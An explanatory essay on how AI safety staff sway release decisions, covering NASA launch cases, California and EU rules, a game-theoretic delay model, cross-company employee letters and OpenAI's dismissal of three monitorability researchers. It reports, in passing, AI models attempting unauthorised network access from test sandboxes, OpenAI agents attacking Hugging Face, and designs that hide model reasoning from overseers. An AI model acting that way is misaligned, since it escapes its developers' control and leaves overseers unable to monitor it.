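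NASA's experience also shows the limits of this structure. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create schedule pressure later. The two officials did not appeal. The shuttle flew safely in July, though that doesn't prove that Griffin judged the risk correctly. The structure had brought the objection to the administrator in plain terms, which had not happened with Columbia, but it had not prevented the flight.

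At an AI company, the authority would also lack a common standard to enforce, because staff at rival firms have not agreed on what test result should stop a release. Engineers who work apart from a project may understand it less well than the people they are checking. The chief executive may also overrule the authority because a rival has just launched a product, whereas the shuttle had no competitor. The authority would be in a stronger position if several developers used the same requirement, since the executive could no longer assume that the rival had ignored it.

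### Duties under Californian and European law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to describe the internal governance that puts their safety frameworks into effect and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't require a veto or an independent safety officer, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promises that were once voluntary can become enforceable.

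The companies can meet this duty without naming a person. The legal framework that OpenAI published in May (OpenAI, 2026) makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible in the European Union. It refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release. It is unclear whether that reference makes the appendix legally binding. The Safety Advisory Group is one of seven officers or groups that may propose changes to the legal framework, and the legal department oversees the process.

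The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding about how firms organise risk management. Under the code, developers should assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and giving independent assurance that this management works. They should also provide enough staff and money for each job. This structure is close to the three lines of defence with a board above them. The code is voluntary, but signing gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

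Both sets of rules require companies to report incidents to governments:

| | California | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent cases | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Other cases | 15 days | 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

California defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to count as deception. The researcher's three attempts to go online almost certainly would not count unless the model had also tried to hide them. The state's suit against OpenAI did not depend on such a report,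 and its title page lists older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Senate Bill 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They are also protected if they report a violation of this law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must also show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least quarterly, so a concern can reach the board without a manager's permission.

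The protection has two gaps. It might not cover a product engineer who noticed the same behaviour, because assessing such risks isn't his job. And the researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that her employer had broken the law, which three attempts in 200 tasks may not provide. Under the European code, companies should not retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities, and should tell their workers about the company's whistleblowing policy every year. Neither text gives the researcher a right to warn a colleague at another developer.

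## What moves a manager who does not report to the safety team

Few safety staff can veto a release, so most have to persuade a manager who is responsible for something else, such as sales or a launch date. Researchers have followed advisers in this position at banks and technology companies, and have reconstructed how engineers failed to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Risk managers at two British banks

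*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) is a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks. The two groups had the same influence on paper. But according to an earlier article, *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), the group at one bank, called "Saxon" in the research, did critical work throughout the organisation, while the group at the other, "Anglo", had little visibility outside its own specialism.

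The researchers attribute much of the difference to toolmaking. Saxon's risk managers made tools that other managers used, such as a quarterly risk report. They also looked inside and outside the bank for problems they could help with, built business managers' ideas into their tools, and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were good at only some of this.

*Do they look to you?* (Silver Hill Writers, 2013), a summary of the research, gives two examples. In the first, a risk group sent divisional managers early drafts of its templates for planning how their business would cope with scenarios such as a recession. The managers discussed the drafts with their senior staff, sent back comments and could see their influence on the final version. In the second, a quarterly report drew on complex models, but the chief risk officer kept it free of jargon and opened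 it with three or four pages of risks marked red, amber or green. A manager who has helped design a template probably finds it harder to dismiss the results. A regular report also saves the risk team from asking for attention each time.

A safety team could draw up a one-page release summary with product managers in the same way. In the imagined release, the executive had to work out for herself what "unauthorised network attempts, 1.5 per cent" meant. "About 15,000 unauthorised attempts a day" is just as short and spares her the calculation. A traffic-light rating would be simpler still, but somebody has to decide where amber turns to red, and a product manager may push for a lenient limit. Saxon's risk managers took suggestions but kept control of the design.

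Two banks are a small sample, and Saxon's leaders may have been more willing to listen. Mikes and colleagues accept that an expert's role has to fit the organisation's strategy and structure. A risk team can also be influential and still be wrong about the risks. Risk managers can gain influence without relying on numbers. *Risk Management and Management Control Systems Integration in Banks* (Crawford and Nilsson, 2018) describes other work by Mikes that contrasts risk managers devoted to measurement with sceptics, who advised top managers on emerging risks and spread their influence further into the organisation. The sceptics' approach may suit AI safety staff better when a hazard is too new to have a track record.

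### Ethics staff and the launch date

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to ethics specialists, but product managers controlled the time, staff and money. A specialist who wanted to relabel a biased dataset might have to ask for the money from the product's budget. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and resistance grew when the specialists' advice threatened those dates. One director said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

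Ethics staff who joined at the design stage could change a product's direction, but teams often called them in after training the model, shortly before launch. By then, following their advice meant a scramble or a delay, and people got angry at suggestions that would have taken little work a few months earlier. AI developers have the same problem with a model's architecture, which they choose early.

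Some interviewees had become skilled at finding allies. One would ask who had the most influence on a product team, then work with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team to decide who should attend when he presented his results. Another rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" and instead offered to help make a better product. This second approach works when customers want the same thing as the adviser. A model that breaks out of its sandbox is a nuisance to the customer whose computer it runs on, so the researcher could present her finding as a quality problem. That would be harder with a danger to people who never used the product.

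Alliances were fragile because the companies kept reorganising. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff also put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, so the products that most needed checking may have been checked the least. The work also took a personal toll on some staff. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to become its whistleblower, without any protection.

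Managers often wanted numbers that nobody had. An intern's team at a company that made its money from users' attention had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. The intern saw no evidence that strong while he was there. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80 or 85 per cent, and there was often no clear answer.

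These accounts come mostly from people who work on ethics. Only four interviewees worked in machine learning without that focus, and many of the more than 150 people the researchers approached declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Fairness is also easier to study than catastrophe, since a company can compare how its product treats existing users. If advisers struggled to produce convincing numbers on fairness, safety staff who warn of an accident that has never happened will probably find it harder.

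### The night before Challenger

Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had feared that the rings would not seal in the cold. The trade publisher SmartBrief notes that it was 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder that day than at any earlier shuttle launch.

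The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch. NASA's managers pressed them for proof. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the engineers had seen gas leak past the rings on a cold flight, but gas had also leaked at 75°F, which seemed to undermine any link with cold. Thiokol's team asked for a break, during which the company's senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking the engineers' agreement.

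After about ten years of research, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger launch to what she called the normalisation of deviance (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1996). She rejected the usual explanation, that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first. Engineers had been finding and fixing problems with the O-rings since the late 1970s, and although new problems appeared, the shuttle kept coming back. Eventually NASA and the engineers closest to the boosters came to regard some damage as an acceptable risk. In Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, Vaughan described a gradual process that ended when "accepting the failure was normal and routine". NASA later went through much the same process with the foam that destroyed Columbia.

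On this account, the engineers' evidence didn't meet the managers' standard of proof. A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't. They had an alarming observation and a plausible cause, but the managers wanted a demonstrated correlation.

Better evidence existed. The engineers compared only the flights with damaged rings, and among those, temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission on the accident also counted the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was less than 0.5 per cent. The statistician Edward Tufte thinks a display of all the flights would probably have changed the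 decision. Aerossurance cautions that it is unclear how much of this information anyone had collated by the time of the decision.

Data from the flights on which nothing went wrong would have made the Thiokol engineers' case. A safety researcher who reports that a model tried three times to go online should likewise report how often earlier models tried to on the same tasks. She also needs uneventful results from rival developers, and if they share only the alarming ones, she may be no better placed than the engineers were.

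### A precedent from a rival

The engineers who asked for a target score would have been easier to satisfy if another company had already set one. If a competitor has published a limit of one unauthorised attempt per 1,000 tasks, the researcher can give her manager a number, show that a company can meet it and still sell its models, and suggest that waiting won't put the product far behind.

The case for using precedents rests more on reasoning than on the field studies, which are mainly about influence inside a company. DuPont's behaviour gives it some support, since the company wanted a treaty that held its European competitors to the same limits. But a precedent can also count against a safeguard. A product manager will notice if a rival releases a similar model without it, and OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own safeguards in some such cases.

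### An illustrative model of delay

A simple model shows how a manager might weigh a warning against competition. She delays a release if

*pL* + *s* > *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

where

- *p* is the chance of a harm that the delay would prevent
- *L* is what that harm would cost the company
- *s* is what the company's own staff would cost it if it ignored the warning, for example by resigning
- *q* is the chance that rivals also wait
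- *a* is the cost of delay if they do
- *b* is the cost of delay if they don't.

The left side is the expected cost of releasing now, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting. In an invented example, let *p* be 2 per cent and *L* be $10 billion, so the expected loss is $200 million. Staff do nothing, so *s* is zero. Delay costs $50 million if rivals wait and $300 million if they don't.

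If the manager is sure that no rival will wait, she releases, because waiting would cost $300 million and releasing $200 million. The expected cost of waiting falls by $2.5 million for each percentage point that *q* rises, and reaches $200 million when *q* is 0.4, because (300 − 200) / (300 − 50) = 0.4. Above that she delays, even if she thinks her rivals are slightly more likely to release than to wait.

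Safety staff can also win the argument when no rival will wait:

| Change to the starting figures | Cost of releasing | Cost of delaying alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $300 million | Release |
| *p* rises to 4 per cent | $400 million | $300 million | Delay |
| *s* rises to $150 million | $350 million | $300 million | Delay |
| *b* falls to $180 million | $200 million | $180 million | Delay |

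Early involvement could produce the last of these, since a team that learns of a fault at the design stage can put the repair into the schedule. An ally on the product team could also lower *b* by finding a quicker repair.

Colleagues at a rival developer can change *p* without promising anything about their own release. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that a faulty test environment caused the model's behaviour, and a 4 per cent chance of harm if the behaviour is real, which makes *p* 2 per cent. The rival then sees the same behaviour in its own model, using a different environment. If that result is nine times as likely when the behaviour is real as when it isn't, she should now be 90 per cent sure that it's real. Her *p* rises to 3.6 per cent and the expected loss to $360 million, so she delays even if nobody else does.

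A matching result from the rival would not change the manager's decision if the rival had borrowed the first company's test environment, because one fault could have misled both teams. The match might then be only one and a half times as likely if the behaviour is real as if it is not. Her confidence that it is real would rise to only 60 per cent and the expected loss to $240 million, so she would still release. Competition law restricts sharing such results less than it restricts an agreement to wait.

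A manager usually has more options than the two in the model. Suppose she can release the product with network access switched off. This loses $40 million in sales but cuts the chance of harm to 0.5 per cent, for a total expected cost of $90 million. That is less than the expected cost of releasing the product as it is or of delaying it alone, and it remains the cheapest option unless she is more than 84 per cent sure that rivals will wait. A safety team that offers a cheap safeguard can therefore succeed where one that asks only for a delay would fail. But if the safeguard works less well than its designers think, the team may have given up a delay that was worth having.

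### The assurance problem

Suppose managers at two rival companies face the starting figures. Each loses $50 million if both delay and has an expected loss of $200 million if both release. Both would prefer that they both delay, but each will release if she thinks the other probably will. Once both plan to release, neither has a reason to switch to delaying on her own.

This is an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer to hunt the stag and will do so if confident enough that the other will too. That confidence would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating even if the other is sure to cooperate.

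A higher cost of waiting turns the managers' problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a company that releases while its rival waits also wins $200 million of business from that rival. A manager who waits gives this up, so *a* is $250 million rather than $50 million. That is more than the expected loss of $200 million, so she releases even if she is certain that her rival will wait. The other manager does the same, though both would have been better off if both had waited. Assuring each manager that the other will wait is therefore not enough, and something has to make it less profitable to release while the other waits.

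Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed such problems when all three worked at OpenAI. They count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, so companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete to build better models. Five conditions make cooperation more likely:

1. High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
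2. Shared upside: each gains more if all of them cooperate.
3. Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
4. Low advantage: a company gains less by breaking ranks while the others cooperate.
5. Shared downside: each loses more if none of them cooperates.

In the delay model, trust is *q*, exposure is *b*, and the advantage of breaking ranks is the $200 million of captured business. Laws and customers can change several of these at once. For example, a fine for careless releases makes breaking ranks less profitable and makes the outcome worse for everyone if they all do it. Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain by being first, don't race to the bottom on safety.

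Managers act on what they believe a delay will cost, so correcting a mistaken belief can be enough to change their decision. Being first isn't always an advantage, because a later company can learn from the first one's research and mistakes, and may know more about what customers and regulators want. If the manager discovered that delaying alone would cost $150 million rather than $300 million, she would delay without any assurance that rivals would too. But the leading developers are closely matched, and Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation harder because each has more to gain by not cooperating.

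Companies have more reason to wait if they expect to face the same choice again. In the version with captured business, a company that doesn't wait while its rival does gains $50 million compared with a joint delay. If the rival responds by not waiting next time, the company then loses $150 million compared with another joint delay. It would refuse to wait only if it thought that a next time was unlikely or didn't matter. That is a real possibility in AI. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single game. A manager who believes that the next model will settle who wins has little reason to worry about her reputation afterwards.

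Trust and distrust between companies both tend to reinforce themselves. A company that shows it is keeping its safeguards gives rivals a reason to keep theirs, while an unexplained shortcut can start a decline in trust. Rivals can see a postponed launch, but they can't easily see whether a company cut its testing from six weeks to two. Askell and colleagues concede that their model assumes companies understand each other's actions perfectly and either cooperate or don't. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing information, as long as each company still chose its own release date.

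### What the manager leaves out

The delay model assumes the manager uses the right *p*. Suppose the true figure is 4 per cent, which is high enough that she should delay whatever her rivals do. If she believes it is 1 per cent, the expected loss looks like $100 million, and she delays only if she is more than 80 per cent sure they will wait. Past success can encourage this mistake, as it did at NASA. A company that ran a 4 per cent risk with every release would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through 20 releases unharmed.

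A demand for an exact *p* can also put the burden of proof on the safety team, as happened to Thiokol's engineers. No one can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident to the nearest percentage point. A more useful question is how high *p* would have to be to justify waiting. With the starting figures and no rival expected to wait, the answer is 3 per cent. The manager then has to say whether she is confident the risk is below 3 per cent, and the researcher doesn't have to prove it is higher.

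A manager may not bear the losses that a release causes her company. The technology workers in Ali and colleagues' study saw that promotion depended on launch dates and product metrics. A manager gets credit for a launch within weeks, and she may have changed jobs by the time a harm appears. This can make her more willing to release a product than even a purely profit-seeking company would want.

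The most serious omission is harm to outsiders, which enters *L* only if the company has to pay for it. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, but the company can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt. The manager still counts an expected loss of $200 million and releases if she expects no rival to wait. Everyone else faces an expected loss of $800 million. Lawsuits can't recover the difference, because the company has no more money to pay. Also, some of the $300 million that delay would cost the company would go to competitors and their customers rather than disappear.

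Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, but just to examine a bad case, and they warn that treating companies this way can make the assumption true. Managers may well care about outsiders. In this example, the manager would delay alone if she gave outsiders' losses more than one-eighth of the weight she gives the company's. But her delay would protect outsiders less if customers switched to a rival's model with the same fault.

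## Staff acting together across firms, and how employers responded

Safety staff who can't persuade a manager with evidence can try to change the consequences of her decision. In the model of delay, she postpones a release if her own staff would make it damaging enough, or if she is confident enough that rivals will wait too. One researcher can do little to influence either condition. In 2026, staff at several developers tried acting together. More than a thousand signed a public statement, and a smaller group worked privately on limits to the design of future models. OpenAI supported the statement but later dismissed three researchers who had pressed for the limits.

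### How a shared belief becomes pressure

Suppose 40 researchers at a developer think a release is unsafe, and each would object publicly if at least 20 colleagues did the same. If each believes only a handful agree, nobody objects. A public list of all 40 researchers' names solves this, because each of them learns what the others think and knows the others have learned it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

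In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was asking Google and OpenAI to allow those uses. The employees argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, which could work only while staff didn't know where the others stood. Google still announced a classified Pentagon contract in April, according to HR NEWS' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, though the letter may have influenced terms that outsiders can't see.

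A threat to leave affects the manager more directly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, values a good AI researcher at tens of millions of dollars. At $12.5 million each, twelve resignations would cost a company $150 million, enough to make the manager in the earlier example delay the release. But the threat works only if it depends on her decision. If the twelve will leave whatever she does, she loses the same amount either way and has no reason to delay.

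The most successful threat of this kind helped return Altman to OpenAI in 2023. Staff who are hard to replace can therefore overrule a company's formal authority, but they may use this power to protect a popular chief executive as readily as to demand more caution.

Staff can also give rival companies some assurance about each other. If the only people able to build a kind of model at two companies all refuse, managers at neither company have to fear that the other will build it first. A joint refusal is harder to arrange than a public letter, because the staff need to know enough about each other's work to believe each other's promises to refuse.

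### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI research may soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, while each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the option to buy time later and did not call for an immediate slowdown, although a CNN report was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026).

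The list had 1,134 signatures that day, almost a quarter of them anonymous, according to a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It soon passed 1,200. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a rough estimate of the share of each company's staff that had signed, calculated by dividing the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The Meta figure in the table comes from the GitHub copy.

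| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Some senior signers | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Chief executive Dario Amodei, chief science officer Jared Kaplan | Supported the statement |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen | Agreed that the world may need to pace development |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Strategy chief Jasjeet Sekhon, safety and alignment head Anca Dragan | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
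| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, vice-president Dawn Song | Declined to comment |

Many of these people are line managers. Amodei can slow Anthropic's own training runs, so his signature is hardly an example of advisers pressuring management. Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is better evidence that leaders and staff at rival companies wanted the same thing from the government than that staff forced their employers to act.

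It did create common knowledge, which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave as a reason for signing. He also wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

An earlier statement attracted far less support inside the companies. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and the public wanted it built. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), only 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, none of them a company leader. By July 2026 the request was milder, company leaders had signed it, and an AI developer had just lost control of its models. Any of these differences could explain much of the increase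 in support.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticized the mild wording. He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" let the public think of models escaping from test environments when some signers meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worthwhile, because fewer people would have signed a blunter text.

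The signers disagreed about what should come next. OpenAI's Leo Gao thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. A chief executive who agreed with Ball could endorse the statement without delaying any training run.

By September, Amodei and Altman were both calling for pacing. The term had come from a safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues, so her idea had reached two chief executives within months. The White House Accord that companies signed that month covers controls and audits within each company but not tools for pacing the whole industry. The subscribers also cite the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in their lawsuit.

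### Earlier warnings and resignations

The one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 was also meant to create common knowledge. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. A year later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter usually known as Right to Warn. According to The Spokesman-Review, they said AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, and called on the companies to be more open and to encourage criticism. They also wanted safe ways for employees to report dangers, some of which California's Senate Bill 53 has since provided.

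Around the same time, many of OpenAI's safety staff left. Fortune (2024) reported that about half had gone by August 2024. Jan Leike complained as he left for Anthropic that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

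Resignations over safety reduce the share of worried researchers at a company. If 40 of a developer's 100 researchers are worried and 20 of them resign, that share falls from 40 to 25 per cent. The remaining 20 may have more leverage the next time they threaten to leave, but they will also lose arguments more easily.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted much more attention. Evaluators had just published a report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which he called a shock. Days later he left, warning publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in the Hindustan Times. Amodei's essay on pacing came out shortly afterwards. Amodei had already signed the July statement, so Coxon can't have changed his mind about pacing in principle. At most, the resignation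 affected when Amodei spoke and how much he promised.

### The attempt to keep models' reasoning readable

A more specific demand concerned the architecture of future models. Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped transformer can send its internal numbers through the same layers several times before writing anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without leaving text for an overseer to read.

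There were signs that monitorability was already falling. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 monitorability paper, had joined OpenAI and was investigating why the monitorability of "Astra-class models" had dropped. He described this work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter he wrote with Wang and Balesni. The letter also quotes Pachocki, who called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Neither Korbak nor Pachocki says in the letter how large the drop was.

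In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason at length without writing down their steps. Mikita Balesni, another lead author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written their own version. They wanted developers to agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people.

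According to the Hindustan Times, Balesni said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the copy he shared. In the letter, the three researchers add that Balesni kept his managers informed and understood that senior people supported the work. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed these details, but Pachocki was in the channel, so research leaders probably knew about the idea.

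It is much less clear who took part at other companies. The three researchers describe the work as cross-company, but have named neither their counterparts nor any developer that accepted the limits. Balesni and Korbak could ask their co-authors on the 2025 paper, but a promise not to build a more capable design would have been a much bigger sacrifice for the co-authors' employers than the measurements the paper recommended.

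### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too warned of a race to build models that nobody can monitor. The three researchers say they weren't the source and had no reason to be, since the article undermined their efforts to agree on limits.

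OpenAI began an investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to The Information, which Greenblatt denies. Korbak had another reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, who was working for METR on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that inquiry.

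OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A week later, the researchers published their letter to the company's safety committees. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The two sides disagree on several points.

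| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company | An investigation found that they had broken clear policies |
| Were the outside contacts proper? | Korbak says talking to METR was his job, and Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
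| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | She had asked the company to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |
| Why did the company dismiss them? | Korbak believes it was because he had warned about monitorability | A "significant breach of trust", not safety concerns |

Much of this remains unverified. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI referred to a breach beyond the matters in the letter and to a "pattern of misconduct", but the company has published no details of either. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. In a post carried by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not told him what he had done wrong or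 when. Nobody has publicly established who spoke to The Information.

Podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same hour but gave each a different reason. Alexander writes that the accusations "now seem to be false", which is too strong because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its evidence. The company had an obvious reason to look for a leak, whatever it thought of the researchers' views, and its research leaders said they agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability requires "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". But OpenAI hasn't explained what Wang did wrong if her access to the executive's email was not the problem. Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped it was only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

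The dismissals may discourage coordination even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders, and can't find out which rule they broke, will probably avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. They have not said so publicly, but their silence isn't evidence for or against his account.

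Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

On 29 October 2026, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman 11 sets of questions, asking among other things what the three researchers had shared and whether he had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They gave him until 13 November to answer but, as members of the minority party, could not compel him to.

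The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to abandon outside evaluators. So far it has not, and in November it reached its agreement with four outside organisations. The researchers' central request has made less progress. OpenAI supports an industry-wide commitment in principle but has not published terms that would rule out any particular design.

Verifying such a commitment would also be difficult. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share certain information with them, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. An evaluator who isn't allowed to know a model's architecture can't easily confirm that its developer has avoided looped transformers. She could still test how readable the model's reasoning is, but only after the company had built it. A narrower arrangement might work,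 in which one inspector sees the architecture and reports only whether it complies.

### Organising under American labour law

Alexander argues that staff who want to stay and press for safety should organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. He doesn't expect them to form an official union, which needs either the employer's voluntary recognition or a majority in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board. Workers in other technology organisations have done this, including staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, who voted for a union by 158 to 14, according to Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing*. The 394 OpenAI employees who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by October were only about 4 per cent of the company's staff, although a union could try to represent a smaller group, such as its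 researchers.

His alternative is what American law calls concerted activity, in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. He claims that employees can do this without an official union, that the company can't fire them for it, and that they can strike. None of these claims comes from a court ruling on AI staff, but older decisions give some idea of how far each would hold.

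The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

That protection is weaker when the complaint concerns the product. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians in a contract dispute with their television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court let the station fire them for disloyalty. A group of researchers who publicly called their company's model dangerous, without connecting this to their own working conditions, might lose in the same way.

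Alexander sees this difficulty and suggests starting with issues that are also about work, such as staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers, and the prospect that AI will take over researchers' own jobs. Job security is clearly a workplace concern, but model design is much less so, and labour law therefore probably wouldn't have protected Balesni's proposal even if he had made it on behalf of a hundred colleagues. Acting together also doesn't give employees a general legal right to disclose trade secrets.

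The law also excludes supervisors and managers. A researcher who can hire or discipline others, or who uses her own judgment to direct their work, may count as a supervisor. Pachocki and Dragan are almost certainly excluded, and many team leaders may be too. The law therefore gives little protection to the staff whose departure would hurt a developer most.

Strikers have less security than Alexander's main argument suggests, as he partly concedes in a footnote. An employer can't fire them for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements, and the strikers are then entitled to return only when suitable jobs open up. Alexander replies that frontier developers can't easily replace dozens of leading researchers. That is probably true, but OpenAI was evidently willing to lose three.

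American law would do little to help Google DeepMind's staff in London. In Britain, a union loses its protection from lawsuits if it calls a strike to support workers at another employer. Some DeepMind employees in London have tried to organise against military work. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned in October, told Democracy Now! that they should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS. She was concerned about how people would use AI rather than whether they could control it, so a group combining her campaign with the safety researchers' might struggle to agree on a demand.

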